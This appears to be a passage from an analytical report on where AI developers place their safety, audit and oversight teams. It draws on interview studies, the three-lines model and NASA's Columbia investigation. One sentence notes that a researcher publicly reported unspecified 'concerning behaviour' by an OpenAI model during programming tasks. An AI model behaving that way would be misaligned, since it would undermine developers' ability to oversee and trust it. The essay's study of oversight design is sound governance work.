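Auditors are the group a developer is most likely to lack. One provider assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has a published framework that describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions. As described, those teams are strong checkers, but the framework scored 0% for both audit and oversight because the graders found no mention of internal auditors, external auditors or a board committee on risk. The framework makes nobody responsible for noticing if the risk teams stop using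 their authority.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a similar separation for models that a company uses internally before release. A team of the company's technical and governance staff would supervise this use, and a board, which could be made up of independent outside experts, would oversee the team. The proposal suits internal use well because the customers and reporters who find faults in public products do not yet have access to these models.

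Critics of the scheme, whose objections Schuett summarises, point to its failures in finance. Owners there have often had more to gain from profit than from caution. Checkers who work too closely with the profit-makers can adopt their attitude to risk, or may not know enough to challenge them. They may also not realise that they see only what the owners choose to show them. Critics also object that several layers of control can make everybody feel safe, because each group relies on the others.

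There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He thought firms could hardly run randomised trials on their own structure, and that each one applies the model differently. He says his own case for it rests on plausibility, and he thought much would depend on how a firm put it into practice.

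### What people who do the work report

The main evidence from inside companies comes from interviews. The earlier studies mostly cover responsible-AI staff who worked on fairness and similar questions before generative AI became a product.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. The interviewees, found through personal recommendations, were asked how responsibility was divided, how employers measured success and what they would change. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 worked on it in their own time on top of another job. Their organisations most commonly acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators. One interviewee said that a new concern always raised the question "Whose job is this?"

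A few organisations had started to create proper roles, some inside product groups, some working across them and some closely tied to legal or policy teams. Rakova and colleagues counted all of these as improvements and did not compare them. They later held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to have the power to stop an AI system without being overruled. The participants were self-selected and cared about the subject. Their proposal also goes further than the powers any of the six firms has given its safety teams, although OpenAI's board committee comes fairly close.

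Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, some in trust-and-safety teams. They also spent about 40 hours at talks and training events in 2022. The interviewees' colleagues were usually friendly, but product managers, who controlled time and money, held the power. Morgan (a pseudonym), a former ethics worker, said that no vice-president would take the team's side if it got "in the way of somebody's product launch".

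Staff without authority had to win people over. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out which member of a product team the others listened to and make sure that person attended his presentation. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Ayesha knew she had to message the engineers, but not too often.

Engineers' goodwill grows with daily contact, which favors placing risk teams close to developers. But closeness can also have a drawback, because staff who depend on that goodwill have a reason to save it for the most serious problems.

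Separating the team from developers did not appear to work better. Ali and colleagues also interviewed Siva, a director outside the ethics teams, who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A central team can do little for a director who thinks he has no problem, unless the company requires him to submit his product to the team.

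Ethics staff in the study wanted both reviews early in development and the authority to require changes before a launch. They seemed to care less about which department provided this access and authority.

More recent research confirms the complaint but doesn't settle where to place these teams. Over 120 of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues report that companies do not give responsible-AI work priority over other development. Staff often have to work within timetables and budgets set by the people who build the model. But nearly any support department would complain of being short of staff and time, so the number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems. The review's more encouraging findings, from about 2023 onwards, are more specialised jobs, earlier testing and, at some companies, performance targets that reward careful documentation.

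Deng and colleagues also say that few studies cover generative AI, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which may have made them more sympathetic to large companies, although their main conclusion is unflattering to them.

Research on trust-and-safety staff comes closer to this subject but doesn't address it directly. Blackwell held her six workshops in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Her participants complained that executives preferred new products to fixing the risks of existing ones, and that staff were cut off from their closest peers in other parts of the company. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, published in 2026, 43 experts from companies, universities and civil society spent six hours in workshops. They expected attackers to benefit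 from generative AI first and defenders to catch up later. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, asked how the technology was changing the work, not whom the staff should report to.

The two studies suggest that the jobs are converging. Trust-and-safety staff want to prevent harm before it reaches users, which brings their work closer to that of developers. Nobody seems to have followed a trust-and-safety team in the months after it took on a generative model. The closest study is the one by Ren and colleagues, based on interviews in China.

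### Columbia and the owner of the requirements

A well-known argument for independence draws on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Some engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage, but the mission's managers did not pursue the request. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to hit it, but foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and the programme had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

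In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture about as much as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements, so managers who needed to launch could also excuse violations of those requirements. The safety staff depended on the programme for their funding and said little at the crucial meetings.

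The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would be responsible for the requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

This is more precise than asking for an independent safety team. The engineers worried about the wing because they knew the shuttle well, but they could not turn to anyone who had authority over the requirement and was not also responsible for delivering a launch. An AI developer could copy this by keeping its testers beside the researchers and giving a different person the power to approve exceptions to the safety framework and decide whether a strange test result is a fault.

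The comparison has limits. NASA had detailed requirements that its managers ignored, whereas AI developers have comparatively few and can rewrite their own frameworks between models, so an authority over requirements would have less to enforce. The shuttle also flew only a few times a year, which left more time for an outside check than a developer has when it releases a new version every few weeks.

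NASA's history also suggests that a new office can change less than its founders hope. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety organisation. NASA created one at headquarters, but it did not gain direct control over the shuttle's safety work.

### What a reorganisation can and cannot prove

The Columbia shuttle investigators tested the physical cause by firing foam at a wing panel, which made a large hole in it. They could not test the organisational cause by experiment, but they had emails, minutes and witnesses. No AI developer appears to have given outsiders comparable access to the history of a safety team.

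Outsiders depend instead on leaks, resignations and company statements. Unhappy staff have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented staff, and companies announce the moves they expect to look good. Researchers also hear from only some of the staff. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Blackwell first approached only industry staff she already knew, for their safety and her own, and most of them still took part anonymously.

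There are also few cases to compare. Suppose a company has two serious incidents in the year before it moves its safety team into research and four in the year after. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, six incidents would split at least that unevenly in favour of the later year about one time in three. Real cases are harder to interpret, because the company will also have released more capable models to more users in the second year.

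The direction of causation is also uncertain. A chief executive impatient with safety work may both move the team and shorten testing, so the move and the next incident have a common cause. A company may reorganise because it has noticed a problem. A well-placed team may also find more faults, so pauses and disclosures become more frequent as the checks improve.

Moving a team does damage, whichever department it joins. One intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and could not find out what the team had already tried. Ethics staff also lost relationships they had built with product teams. If a safety team performs badly in the first months after a transfer, the cause may therefore be the transfer rather than the new department.

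The unsigned article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* presents the reorganisation as OpenAI's response to Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, who had publicly described concerning behaviour in its GPT-5.6 model during programming tasks. The article contains no evidence that one led to the other, and Mark Chen's memo gave different reasons. A supporter of the reorganisation would make the same mistake by crediting it, on timing alone, with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months later.

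Better evidence could be gathered, though mostly by the companies themselves. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used a controlled experiment, and only three observed people closely at their work. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and a similar study could follow a safety team before and after a move. Another option is to compare units within one company, which removes many of the differences between companies. A survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, cited by Schuett, compared audited and unaudited units in this way. It found that managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk, though perceived risk is a subjective measure.

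A developer that moved its safety staff one product group at a time could make the same comparison with more objective data. It would need to record when a tester reported each finding, what the tester asked for, what the developers changed and whether the launch date moved. Companies with a launch review probably already have most of this information. Until one of them publishes it, the safest things to infer from an organisation chart are whom a worried tester has to persuade and what else that person has promised to deliver.
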